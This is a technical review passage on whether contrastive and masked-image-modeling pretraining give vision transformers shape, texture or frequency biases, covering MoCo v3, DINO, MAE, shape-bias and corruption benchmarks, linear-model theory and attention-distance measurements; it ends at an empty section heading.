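# Shape, texture and frequency biases in contrastive and masked-image-modeling vision models

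## Two ways to pretrain a vision transformer, and what a bias is

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and relates them to one another through an operation called attention. Engineers usually train one in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces general-purpose features from a large set of images, often without labels. The second adapts those features to a task such as naming the object in a photograph.

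Pretraining without labels needs a substitute task, and two families of task dominate. Joint-embedding methods take two altered versions of one image and train the network to give them matching outputs. This family includes contrastive learning, which also pushes apart the outputs for different images, and self-distillation, which does not. Masked image modeling (MIM) hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in.

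Networks from both families can classify photographs accurately, but they may use different evidence. One network may rely mostly on an object's outline, and another on its surface pattern. In this literature, a bias is a systematic reliance on one kind of visual evidence when several kinds would work. Biases matter in practice because noise, blur and poor light destroy some kinds of evidence sooner than others.

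### Patches, tokens and attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT in its standard form. The model divides a typical input image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it holds 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of the 196 patch tokens. The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and its final state is used as a summary of the whole image.

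All 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the common ViT-Base and 24 in ViT-Large. Each layer computes three vectors from every token, called its query, key and value. Attention compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the token. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately.

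A patch showing a cat's ear can therefore take in information from a patch showing its tail in the first layer. Convolutional networks (CNNs), the older standard, combine only neighbouring positions at each step. The ViT has almost no such restriction built in, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that it has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch. The architecture doesn't determine whether a trained network combines distant patches or mostly adjacent ones, so the training objective can have a large influence on this.

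### A contrastive update: MoCo v3

In *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Chen, Xie and He (2021) applied contrastive learning to the ViT with a method called MoCo v3. Each update uses a batch of 4,096 images. The program takes two random crops of each image and alters them in ways described below. One encoder turns the first crop into a vector *q*, the query, and a second encoder turns the other crop into a vector *k*, the key. Small add-on networks, removed after pretraining, compute both vectors from the class token. Both vectors have length one, so their dot product measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1.

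The loss for one query, InfoNCE, is

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\ln p_1, \qquad p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4096} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here *s₁* is the query's similarity to the key from the same image, the other 4,095 values of *s* are its similarities to the keys from the other images in the batch, and τ is the temperature, a constant set to 0.2. The fraction *p₁* is the probability of picking the right key out of 4,096. If every key matches the query equally well, the loss is ln 4,096, about 8.3. If the right key matches perfectly and all the others have similarity zero, the loss is about 3.4. The two crops then swap roles, and the program adds the second loss to the first. Gradient descent adjusts only the first encoder. The second encoder's weights move one per cent of the way towards the first's at each step, so they are a running average of the first encoder's past weights.

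InfoNCE rewards any property that survives the alterations and differs from image to image. That property could be shape, but it could also be a characteristic colour scheme or a distinctive coat of fur. The loss also applies only to the class token, so it does not directly constrain individual patch tokens. Chen and colleagues removed the position vectors, which left the network with an unordered set of patches, and accuracy on ImageNet (about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes) fell only from 76.5% to 74.9%. This suggests that the loss requires the network to learn little about spatial arrangement.

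Much therefore depends on the alterations, called augmentations. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) introduced the self-distillation method BYOL, and its augmentation recipe became a model for later work. The recipe takes a crop covering 8 to 100% of the image's area, resizes it to 224 pixels, and mirrors it half the time. It shifts the colours in 80% of cases and removes them in 20%. The first view always gets a Gaussian blur with a width (standard deviation) of 0.1 to 2 pixels. The second view is blurred 10% of the time and solarized, meaning its brighter pixels are inverted, 20% of the time. MoCo v3 uses the same six kinds of augmentation.

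### A self-distillation update: DINO

DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, drops the comparison with other images. It uses two networks of identical design, a student and a teacher. Each network converts its class token into a list of *K* scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as if the network were sorting images into *K* unnamed categories. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two outputs,

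$$H(P_t(x),P_s(x')) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_t(x)^{(i)}\log P_s(x')^{(i)}$$

where *P_t* is the teacher's distribution for one view *x* and *P_s* the student's for another view *x′* of the same image. Gradient descent changes the student. The teacher's weights follow as a moving average of the student's.

Without negative examples, both networks could match perfectly by producing the same output for every image. DINO prevents this collapse with two operations on the teacher's scores. Centering subtracts a running average, which keeps any one category from dominating but makes the output more uniform. Sharpening uses a low temperature, which has the opposite effect. Caron and colleagues found that the two together are enough to prevent collapse.

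The views differ in size. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) lists the usual settings as two large crops, each covering about a third of the image or more, and eight small ones, each covering between 5% and about a third. The teacher processes only the large crops, while the student processes all ten. That makes 18 pairs per image, and in 16 of them the student gets a small crop and has to reproduce the teacher's output for a large one. The loss therefore rewards features of the whole image that can be predicted from a part of it. Colour changes, blur and solarization follow BYOL. The successor, DINOv2, adds a second loss on masked patches, so it belongs partly to both families.

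### A masked update: MAE

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, proposed the best-known masked method, MAE. It picks 147 of the 196 patches at random (75%) and removes them. The encoder, a normal ViT, processes only the 49 that remain. A smaller network, the decoder, then receives the 49 encoded tokens plus 147 copies of one learned placeholder, each with its position marked, and outputs 768 pixel values for every hidden patch. The loss is the mean squared error over the set *M* of hidden patches:

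$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{768\,|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2$$

where *x̂ᵢ* is the predicted patch and *xᵢ* the real one. Gradient descent updates encoder and decoder together, and only the encoder survives pretraining.

This loss rewards predicting the right brightness and colour at each hidden pixel, including surface detail that a model can ignore under a contrastive loss. But it is limited as a way to teach texture. When several fillings are equally plausible, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, which is blurry. Copying from neighbouring patches also often fails when three quarters of the image is missing. He and colleagues chose the high ratio for that reason, to force the model to draw on whole objects and scenes. In a common variant, the model predicts each patch's pixels after the patch's mean is subtracted and the result is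 divided by its standard deviation, which strengthens local contrast.

MAE needs little augmentation, usually just cropping and mirroring, because the random mask already changes the task each time. In experiments by He and colleagues, adding colour changes lowered accuracy slightly, and the network reached 84.0% after fine-tuning with no augmentation, against 84.9% with random crops. BYOL loses 13 percentage points when cropping is its only augmentation, and SimCLR, another contrastive method, loses 28. So standard MoCo v3 and DINO networks train on blurred, recoloured images, unlike standard MAE networks, and this difference could itself produce different biases.

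Other masked methods differ from MAE in their targets or decoders. BEiT predicts discrete codes, produced by a separately trained network, instead of pixels. SimMIM replaces MAE's decoder with a shallow prediction head.

### Shape bias

The usual test of shape against texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface of another, to make 1,280 pictures with contradictory cues, for instance a cat's form covered in elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

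$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}$$

Human observers scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%.

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A network whose answer matches the shape in 8 pictures out of 100, the texture in 2 and neither in the other 90 has a shape bias of 80%. The score measures a preference between the two cues and is only a weak indication of how well a network can recognise shapes.

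Geirhos and colleagues defined shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including inner contours. They defined texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a picture packed with bottles counts as a texture even though each bottle has a shape.

### Image frequency

Any image is a sum of striped patterns that fade smoothly between dark and light, at various frequencies, angles and strengths. A pattern's frequency is the number of dark-light cycles that fit across the image. If one dark band and one light band fill the whole width, the frequency is one cycle per image. A 224-pixel-wide image can hold at most 112 cycles, with every other column of pixels dark. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur, gravel, print and sensor noise.

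Blur removes high frequencies first. The strongest blur in the BYOL recipe, 2 pixels wide, halves the strength of patterns at about 21 cycles per image and leaves about 2% of the strength of those at 50. In a photo of a cat, that blur removes the fur texture but keeps the silhouette. This is the intuition behind linking outlines with low frequencies and texture with high ones, as the literature commonly does. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), for example, describes low-frequency components as typically associated with shape.

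The association of shape with low frequencies and texture with high ones is only a rule of thumb. Sharp edges need high frequencies. For example, four pairs of crisp black and white bars across an image contain sine waves at 4, 12, 20 and 28 cycles per image, and so on, with strengths falling as 1, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. A line drawing is all shape, yet much of its content is at high frequencies. Texture can also be coarse, like the patches on a giraffe seen close up.

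Results from Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shape bias differs from a reliance on low frequencies. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random artworks, which raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The new network withstood almost every distortion better than the ordinary one. The exception was blur, where it did worse, perhaps because it relied on sharp edges. Blur mostly removes high frequencies, so a network that relied on low ones should have handled it best.

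A second quantity with a similar name, token-map frequency, describes how quickly the patch tokens of one layer change across the 14-by-14 grid. Its maximum is 7 cycles per image. It describes the network's internal representation, so a high value does not by itself show that the network uses fine detail in the picture.

### Common corruptions and ImageNet-C

Robustness here means keeping accuracy when images degrade in ordinary ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's validation images. They sorted the corruptions into four groups:

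- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

None of these targets a particular network. The benchmark measures average performance under degradation, whereas adversarial tests measure performance under the worst small change an attacker could make.

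The main score is the mean corruption error. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early CNN. The score is the average of the 15 ratios, scaled so that AlexNet gets 100; ResNet-50 gets 76.7. A network can get a low score just by being accurate on clean images, so they also define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first and measures only the error that the corruption adds. They discourage training on the test corruptions. Joint-embedding methods bend this rule slightly, since they usually train with Gaussian blur.

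### Linear probing and fine-tuning

A newly pretrained network cannot classify images, so every test of its shape bias or robustness first needs a classifier. Linear probing freezes the network and trains a single linear layer on its output. Fine-tuning continues to train the whole network on labelled images. The choice of method can reverse the ranking of two models. With ViT-Large on ImageNet, MoCo v3 is more accurate than MAE under linear probing (77.6% vs. 73.5%) but slightly less accurate after fine-tuning (84.1% vs. 84.9%).

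Part of the explanation is that a linear layer can use only what a weighted sum can separate, and much of the useful information in a masked network can't be separated that way. When He and colleagues unfroze only the last of MAE's 24 layers, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%. The final layers of a masked network may also specialise in reconstruction. With a one-layer decoder, MAE scored 65.5% under linear probing, against 73.5% with eight layers, because a deeper decoder does more of the pixel reconstruction and leaves less to the encoder. After fine-tuning, the scores were nearly identical, at 84.8% and 84.9%.

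The probe may also read the wrong token. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) argues that linear probing suits joint-embedding networks, whose loss trains one global summary, but underestimates masked networks, which spread class information over the patch tokens. Attentive probing addresses this by keeping the network frozen and learning how much weight to give each patch before the linear layer. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) uses both attentive probing and a linear probe on the unweighted average of the patch tokens.

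In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the differences between linear and fine-tuned results across 26 pretrained networks to the architecture, ViT or ResNet, rather than to the pretraining family. This is a good reason to be careful with comparisons that mix architectures, but it cannot explain the reversal between MoCo v3 and MAE, since both used ViT-Large.

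A linear probe shows which visual cues are easy to read from the frozen features. Fine-tuning trains every layer on labels, usually with new augmentations, so it shows how much of a pretrained model's preference remains after that training.

### The hypothesis

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) claimed in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* that contrastive learning makes a ViT rely on global, low-frequency information and therefore on shape, and that masked image modeling makes it rely on local, high-frequency information and therefore on texture. Their evidence comes mainly from two ViT-Base networks, MoCo v3 for contrastive learning and SimMIM for masked image modeling.

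## Theory: why the objectives should learn different features

Park and colleagues drew their hypothesis from trained networks that differ in more than their loss, notably in their augmentations. A mathematical model can isolate the effect of the loss by holding everything else fixed, but the network it describes is far simpler than a real ViT.

### Attention in a one-layer transformer

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) worked out what gradient descent does to a very small transformer under masked reconstruction and under contrastive learning.

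Each artificial image has $P$ patches and belongs to one of several clusters, which determines how the patches divide into areas. All patches in an area have the same content, $z\,v$, where $v$ is a feature vector specific to that area and $z$ is a strength that varies between images. The feature vectors are mutually orthogonal. One global area has on the order of $P^{\kappa_c}$ patches, with $\kappa_c$ above one half. The other areas are local and each have on the order of $P^{\kappa_s}$ patches, with $\kappa_s$ at most one half. With the usual 196 patches, $\kappa_c=0.9$ and $\kappa_s=0.4$ would give a global area of about 116 patches and local areas of about 8, so ten local areas would fill the rest of the image.

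The network has one attention layer with a single head. Its only trainable part is a matrix that combines the query and key maps. This matrix starts at zero, so every patch at first spreads its attention evenly. The output at each position is the attention-weighted average of the patches. The position vectors are fixed and orthogonal to one another and to the features.

Take masked reconstruction first, and suppose a hidden patch lies in area $j$. Let $A_i$ be the share of its attention that goes to visible patches in area $i$. Hidden patches contain zeros, so attention to them contributes nothing. The prediction is $\sum_i A_i z_i v_i$, and because the features are at right angles, the squared error is

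$$(1-A_j)^2 z_j^2+\sum_{i\neq j}A_i^2 z_i^2$$

This is zero only when $A_j=1$, meaning all of the patch's attention goes to visible patches in its own area. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent comes arbitrarily close to this solution for patches in both global and local areas.

The course of training depends on how unequal the areas are. Attention is initially uniform, so most of its weight falls on the global area, which worsens predictions for patches in local areas. Huang and colleagues define an information gap, $\Delta=(1-\kappa_s)-2(1-\kappa_c)$, which is 0.4 in the example. When $\Delta$ is positive, the gradient that reduces a local patch's attention to the global feature is at first larger than the gradient that increases attention to its own feature, by a factor of order $P^{\Delta}$ (about 8 in the example). Training therefore has two phases, in which local patches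 first unlearn the global feature and then learn their own. When $\Delta$ is negative, they learn their own feature directly.

In the contrastive case, the network averages its outputs over all positions into one vector, and the similarity of two views is the dot product of their vectors. If all strengths are 1 and nothing is hidden, that similarity is $\sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the share of attention that area $i$ receives, averaged over all positions. Even attention gives $0.59^2+10\times0.04^2$, or about 0.37. If every patch instead attended to its own area, as masked reconstruction requires, the averages and the similarity would be the same. If all patches attended to one common area, the similarity would be 1. The loss thus rewards agreement between positions but not diversity.

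Attending to any single area would be enough, but the global area starts with the most attention and so receives the largest gradients. Huang and colleagues prove that every position ends up giving all but a vanishing share of its attention to the global area, even when the areas are only slightly imbalanced.

This result supports the global-versus-local half of the hypothesis, and it fits the nearly identical attention maps that Park and colleagues found across positions in MoCo v3. It gives much less support to the half about shape and texture. "Global" here means only that a feature covers many patches. Huang and colleagues give an animal's fur colour as an example of a global feature, so a contrastive network that attended only to fur would satisfy the theorem. The model also has no outlines, since all patches in an area are identical.

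Some of the assumptions make the theory fit certain methods better than others. Random masking is the only augmentation, so the contrastive result does not account for colour changes or blur. Huang and colleagues also add random noise to the patches, only in the contrastive case, to rule out trivial solutions. The masked result describes what hidden patches attend to, so it fits SimMIM, whose encoder processes placeholders for those patches, better than MAE, whose encoder does not. The theorem does not cover self-distillation.

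### Which components a linear model keeps

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied when linear networks without attention discard variation that is irrelevant to the later task. Both families of loss have exact solutions for these networks.

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the data and $\tau$ a random augmentation. The reconstruction problem trains an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$ to recover the original from an altered copy:

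$$\min_{E,D}\ \frac1n\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\lVert x_i-DE\,\tau(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The joint-embedding problem trains a single map $W$ to give two altered copies the same output:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac1n\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\lVert W\tau_1(x_i)-W\tau_2(x_i)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[W\tau(x_i)\tau(x_i)^{\top}W^{\top}\big]=I_k$$

The constraint makes the $k$ outputs uncorrelated and gives each the same average size. This prevents collapse, as negative examples do in contrastive learning.

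Write $C$ for the covariance of the data and $\Sigma$ for the covariance that the augmentation adds. The best reconstruction encoder is

$$E^{*}=T\,P_k^{\top}(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$$

where $P_k$ holds the $k$ leading right singular vectors of $C(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$ and $T$ is any invertible matrix. The best joint-embedding map is

$$W^{*}=U\,Q_k^{\top}S^{-1/2}$$

where $Q_k$ holds the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $S^{-1/2}GS^{-1/2}$ and $U$ is any rotation. $S$ is the average of $\tau(x)\tau(x)^{\top}$, and $G$ is the same quantity computed after averaging the altered copies of each image. For an augmentation that only adds random noise with mean zero, $S=C+\Sigma$ and $G=C$.

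In words, each method gives every direction in the data a score and keeps the $k$ directions with the highest scores. When the data and the augmentation vary along the same axes, a direction with data variance $c$ and augmentation variance $s$ has these scores:

$$\text{reconstruction: }\frac{c}{\sqrt{c+s}}\qquad\qquad\text{joint embedding: }\frac{c}{c+s}$$

If both variances grow a hundredfold, the reconstruction score grows tenfold and the joint-embedding score stays the same. Reconstruction therefore favours high-variance components, while joint embedding favours components that the augmentation barely changes, whatever their variance.

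Van Assel and colleagues then add irrelevant noise to the data, along axes separate from the useful signal. Their augmentation has two parts: a general random disturbance, and $\alpha$ times a fresh sample of the same noise that contaminates the data. The number $\alpha$ measures how well the augmentation is aligned with the noise. Let $v_j$ be the variance of signal component $j$, $\gamma_i$ the variance of noise component $i$, and $\theta$ the variance of the general disturbance along either. With unlimited data, each method discards the noise if and only if $\alpha^2$ exceeds a threshold:

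$$\alpha_{\text{JE}}^2=\max_i\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}-\frac{\theta_i}{\gamma_i}\right),\qquad \delta=\min_j\frac{v_j}{v_j+\theta_j}$$

$$\alpha_{\text{RC}}^2=\max_i\left(\frac{\gamma_i}{\eta^2}-\frac{\theta_i}{\gamma_i}-1\right),\qquad \eta=\min_j\frac{v_j}{\sqrt{v_j+\theta_j}}$$

Both formulas come from requiring the lowest-scoring signal component to score higher than every noise component. A corollary shows that reconstruction has the lower threshold when all noise variances are below $\eta^2/\delta$, and joint embedding does when they are all above it.

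An example with one signal component, one noise component and room to keep only one of them shows the difference. Let the signal have variance 4, and let the general disturbance have variance 1 on the signal and 0 on the noise. Then $\delta=0.8$ and $\eta^2=3.2$. Joint embedding needs $\alpha^2$ above 0.25 at any noise level. Reconstruction needs no alignment when the noise variance is 2, since its threshold is negative, but it needs $\alpha^2$ above 2.125 when the noise variance is 10. The thresholds cross at $\eta^2/\delta=4$, where the noise is exactly as strong as the signal. The scores behind these numbers are:

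| Noise variance | α² | Joint embedding: signal / noise | Reconstruction: signal / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 / 1.00, keeps noise | 1.79 / 1.41, keeps signal |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 / 0.67, keeps signal | 1.79 / 1.15, keeps signal |
| 10 | 0 | 0.80 / 1.00, keeps noise | 1.79 / 3.16, keeps noise |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.80 / 0.67, keeps signal | 1.79 / 2.58, keeps noise |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.80 / 0.29, keeps signal | 1.79 / 1.69, keeps signal |

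With $\alpha=0$, joint embedding keeps the noise even when it is weak, because a component that no augmentation changes is identical in both views and so gets a perfect score. More data doesn't help either method below its threshold. With enough labelled examples, however, a supervised linear classifier learns to ignore the noise under any augmentation. Van Assel and colleagues tested these predictions with linear models on handwritten digits, clothing images and gene-expression data with artificial noise, and the results agreed.

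The theorems are not stated in terms of frequency, but the joint-embedding solution also applies to blur. Blur multiplies each frequency component of an image by a factor $g$ between 0 and 1. A component's score is $(\text{mean of }g)^2/(\text{mean of }g^2)$, whatever the component's variance. If the blur width is uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 2 pixels, the range in the BYOL recipe, the score is almost exactly 1 at 5 cycles per image and about 0.62 at 50. A linear joint-embedding model trained on such views would be biased toward low frequencies because of the blur. Under this analysis, the same loss could produce a different bias with other augmentations.

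### Learning from corrupted images

Van Assel and colleagues also trained full-sized networks, using a ViT-Base for MAE and DINO and a ResNet-50 for BYOL. They used ImageNet-C corruptions to control the amount of irrelevant variation, and measured accuracy with a linear probe. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the mildest and strongest corruption levels.

| Method | Pixelation, severity 1 → 5 | Gaussian noise, 1 → 5 | Zoom blur, 1 → 5 |
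|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 |
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 |
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 |

Averaged over the three corruptions, MAE lost 25.1% of its accuracy between severity 1 and severity 5, while DINO lost 10.5% and BYOL lost 12.4%.

These figures measure how well each method learns from corrupted data. Van Assel and colleagues applied one fixed corruption to each training image, then trained the network on the same degraded images for 500 epochs. The results don't show how a network trained on clean photographs performs on noisy ones, which is what robustness tests usually measure.

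The results cover three of the 15 corruptions, and reduced contrast is not among them. The paper calls its dataset ImageNet in some places and ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, in another. This makes the absolute accuracies hard to compare with other work, though it matters less for the comparison between methods.

The experiment fits the theory only loosely. Gaussian noise is the closest match, but it affects every pixel and so also falls on the useful components, while in the theorem the noise lies on separate axes. Zoom blur and pixelation mainly remove detail, so the corollary does not directly predict MAE's larger losses on them. Linear probing also understates masked networks in general, and it could exaggerate the gap if it understates them more as the corruption becomes more severe. Smaller experiments tested the alignment result more directly by adding the corruption to the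 augmentations, which usually improved joint-embedding networks.

### High variance but low frequency

The hypothesis associates masked image modeling with high frequencies, but if reconstruction favours components with high variance, it should favour low frequencies. The power of a typical photograph falls roughly with the square of frequency, so a component at 40 cycles per image has about a hundredth of the power of one at 4.

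Experiments support the variance argument. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, ranked the directions of pixel space by how much of the variance they explain in Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. They then trained and tested a small CNN on images that contained only some of these directions. The network reached 45% accuracy with the top directions, which explain 90% of the variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which explain only 20%. Autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, learned the top directions first and the more useful bottom ones much later. Balestriero and LeCun see this as a reason MAE needs such long training.

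The MAE variant with per-patch normalization could resolve the conflict for some masked networks. A wave with 14 cycles per image completes one cycle within a 16-pixel patch, so subtracting patch means leaves it unchanged. The subtraction removes about 40% of the variance of a wave at 7 cycles and about 93% at 2 cycles, so the target consists largely of detail finer than a patch.

Experiments by He and colleagues show that this detail improves accuracy slightly. With ViT-Large, normalization raised accuracy from 84.9% to 85.4% after fine-tuning and from 73.5% to 73.9% under linear probing. Accuracy fell to 84.6% and 72.3% when the model instead predicted only the 96 highest-variance components of each patch, which omit most fine detail. But the hypothesis cannot depend on normalization alone, because SimMIM, the main masked network in the study by Park and colleagues, predicts raw pixel values.

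Network size is a second reason a model might keep fine detail. In the linear theory, a model drops low-variance components because it has room for only $k$ directions. A ViT-Large token has 1,024 numbers, while a patch has 768, so the encoder has room for both coarse and fine content. Balestriero and LeCun accept that a large enough encoder can hold both. For large networks, their argument mainly predicts that low frequencies are learned first and that much of the error remaining late in training is in fine detail. MAE's linear-probe accuracy was still rising after 1,600 epochs, which is consistent with this account but could have other causes.

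A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that a model has learned particular features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one model in each pair. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%.

The simplest resolution is that the two claims concern different frequencies. The variance argument is about image frequency, while the Fourier analysis by Park and colleagues is about token-map frequency, or how quickly tokens vary from one position to the next. A checkerboard with squares the size of one patch is low in the first and high in the second. Its main frequency is 7 cycles per image in each direction, out of a possible 112, but its token map alternates at every step, the fastest variation possible. A masked network must predict different content at each position, so its tokens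 need to differ from place to place. This raises token-map frequency even if the content is only the average colour of each patch. Conversely, attention that is the same at every position adds the same vector to all tokens, so it doesn't increase the differences between them.

The variance argument explains the Fourier analysis, but it does not predict a separate result about image frequency. When Park and colleagues added noise to the images themselves, they found that the masked network was more sensitive to high frequencies.

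### Masking as occlusion

Balestriero and LeCun also compared masking with other ways of corrupting the input. They proved that in a linear model, adding equal Gaussian noise to every pixel does not change what the network learns for later tasks, because the reconstruction score $c/\sqrt{c+s}$ still ranks directions by $c$ when $s is the same for all of them. Masking can change the ranking, but it doesn't always help. In their calculations, masking brought reconstruction closer to classification on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, but masks larger than one pixel moved the two further apart on handwritten Arabic digits.

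Kong and Zhang argue in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* that masked image modeling teaches a network features that stay the same when part of the image is missing. They conclude that it is an implicit form of joint embedding.

Their derivation starts from the MAE loss. Let $f$ be the encoder, $d$ the decoder, and $x_{\text{vis}}$ and $x_{\text{hid}}$ the visible and hidden parts of an image. Suppose the encoder loses almost no information. Then some second decoder $d'$ can recover the hidden part from its own encoding, so that $d'(f(x_{\text{hid}}))\approx x_{\text{hid}}$. Substituting this for the target gives

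$$\lVert d(f(x_{\text{vis}}))-x_{\text{hid}}\rVert^2\;\approx\;\lVert d(f(x_{\text{vis}}))-d'(f(x_{\text{hid}}))\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side compares two views of one image, as a joint-embedding loss does. The views are complementary sets of patches, and the decoders are part of the similarity measure. However, the loss only requires the decoded outputs to agree, and different decoders can produce the same output from two different encodings. The argument therefore leaves open whether the features themselves become invariant, which has to be tested empirically.

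Kong and Zhang tested for invariance to missing patches by comparing each network's features for whole images with its features for the same images with 10% to 90% of their patches removed. MAE's features remained very similar, while those of MoCo v3 and a supervised network changed more, especially when most of the image was missing. Fine-tuning weakened MAE's invariance but did not remove it.

They also replaced the reconstruction loss with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, but kept the masks. The resulting network, C-MAE, reached 82.9% after fine-tuning, against 83.1% for an MAE trained equally long, and was similarly insensitive to missing patches. C-MAE applies the loss to each patch token separately, and applying it only to the class token gave 82.5%. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, attention collapses under a contrastive loss on a single averaged vector. Some of the differences between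 the families may therefore depend more on whether the loss acts on each patch or on a summary of the image than on whether it is contrastive.

C-MAE did not train properly until Kong and Zhang added colour augmentation. They suspected that it had been matching views by colour, since two sets of patches from one photograph usually have similar colours. The linear theory predicts this behaviour for joint embedding, which keeps whatever its augmentations leave unchanged. It is also evidence against the idea that a contrastive loss alone makes a model learn shape.

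Another experiment suggests that much of the benefit of masked pretraining has little to do with the content of the images. Kong and Zhang pretrained MAE on a single image for five epochs, with strong augmentation, and then fine-tuned it on all of ImageNet. The network reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for one trained from scratch for as many epochs as the fine-tuning. When both methods were pretrained on 1,000 images, MoCo v3 did better than MAE under linear probing (37.3% vs. 13.8%) but worse after fine-tuning (79.2% vs. 82.2%). A network can't learn much about the shapes or textures of a thousand classes from one image, so the advantage after fine-tuning is weak evidence for a preference between shape and texture.

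Invariance to occlusion does not clearly favour shape or texture. Texture and colour repeat across an object, so they tend to survive masking. If a random three quarters of a cat photograph is masked, some fur will almost certainly remain visible, while the outline of an ear may be gone. But to fill in the missing ear, a network must also infer where it belongs, and it can do that only from the arrangement of the visible parts.

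## What measurements inside the networks show

Huang and colleagues' theorem predicts that attention under a contrastive loss becomes the same at every position. Park and colleagues had already looked for this in their MoCo v3 and SimMIM networks, both pretrained on ImageNet. They recorded the attention weights and patch tokens at each layer while the networks processed ImageNet validation images.

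Repeating the attention measurements on DINO, BEiT, MAE and a MoCo v3 variant without the slowly updated second encoder showed the same division between networks. Most of the other measurements cover only the main pair, so they may partly reflect SimMIM's design.

### Attention distance

Each layer of a ViT runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. ViT-Base has 12 per layer. A head's attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by the attention they receive:

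$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{k}\pi(k\mid q)\,\lVert r_q-r_k\rVert$$

Here $N$ is the number of patches, $\pi(k\mid q)$ is the share of patch $q$'s attention that goes to patch $k$, and $r_q$ and $r_k$ are their positions in the image. The result is comparable to the size of the region a CNN unit responds to.

Park and colleagues found that attention distance was much higher in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM, most clearly in the later layers. They concluded that MoCo v3 captures global patterns such as the shape of an object, and that SimMIM may have trouble recognizing whole objects.

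Other groups have confirmed the difference in attention distance. Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, found that every layer of SimMIM has both local and global attention heads, and that the average distance shrinks slightly with depth. MoCo v3 behaved much like a supervised ViT, with local attention in the lower layers and global attention in the higher ones.

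Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, compared six networks: DINO, MoCo v3, MAE, BEiT, a supervised ViT and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. All six had many global attention heads in the first layers and became more local around layers 3 to 6. After that, attention widened again in DINO, MoCo v3, CLIP and the supervised network, until the last layers had only global heads. MAE and BEiT kept a mixture of local and global heads, with a shorter average attention distance.

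How attention distance relates to shape is less clear, because local attention could help with shape as much as with texture. To follow an outline, a network has to compare neighbouring patches. Walmer and colleagues found heads in every network they studied that attend to a patch at a fixed offset, such as the one directly above. They argue that a ViT needs these heads to check whether two features lie next to each other in a particular arrangement, which a convolution does automatically. In DINO and MoCo v3, the heads typically occur only in the first three to six layers, while MAE and BEiT also have them in deeper layers.

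### Attention collapse

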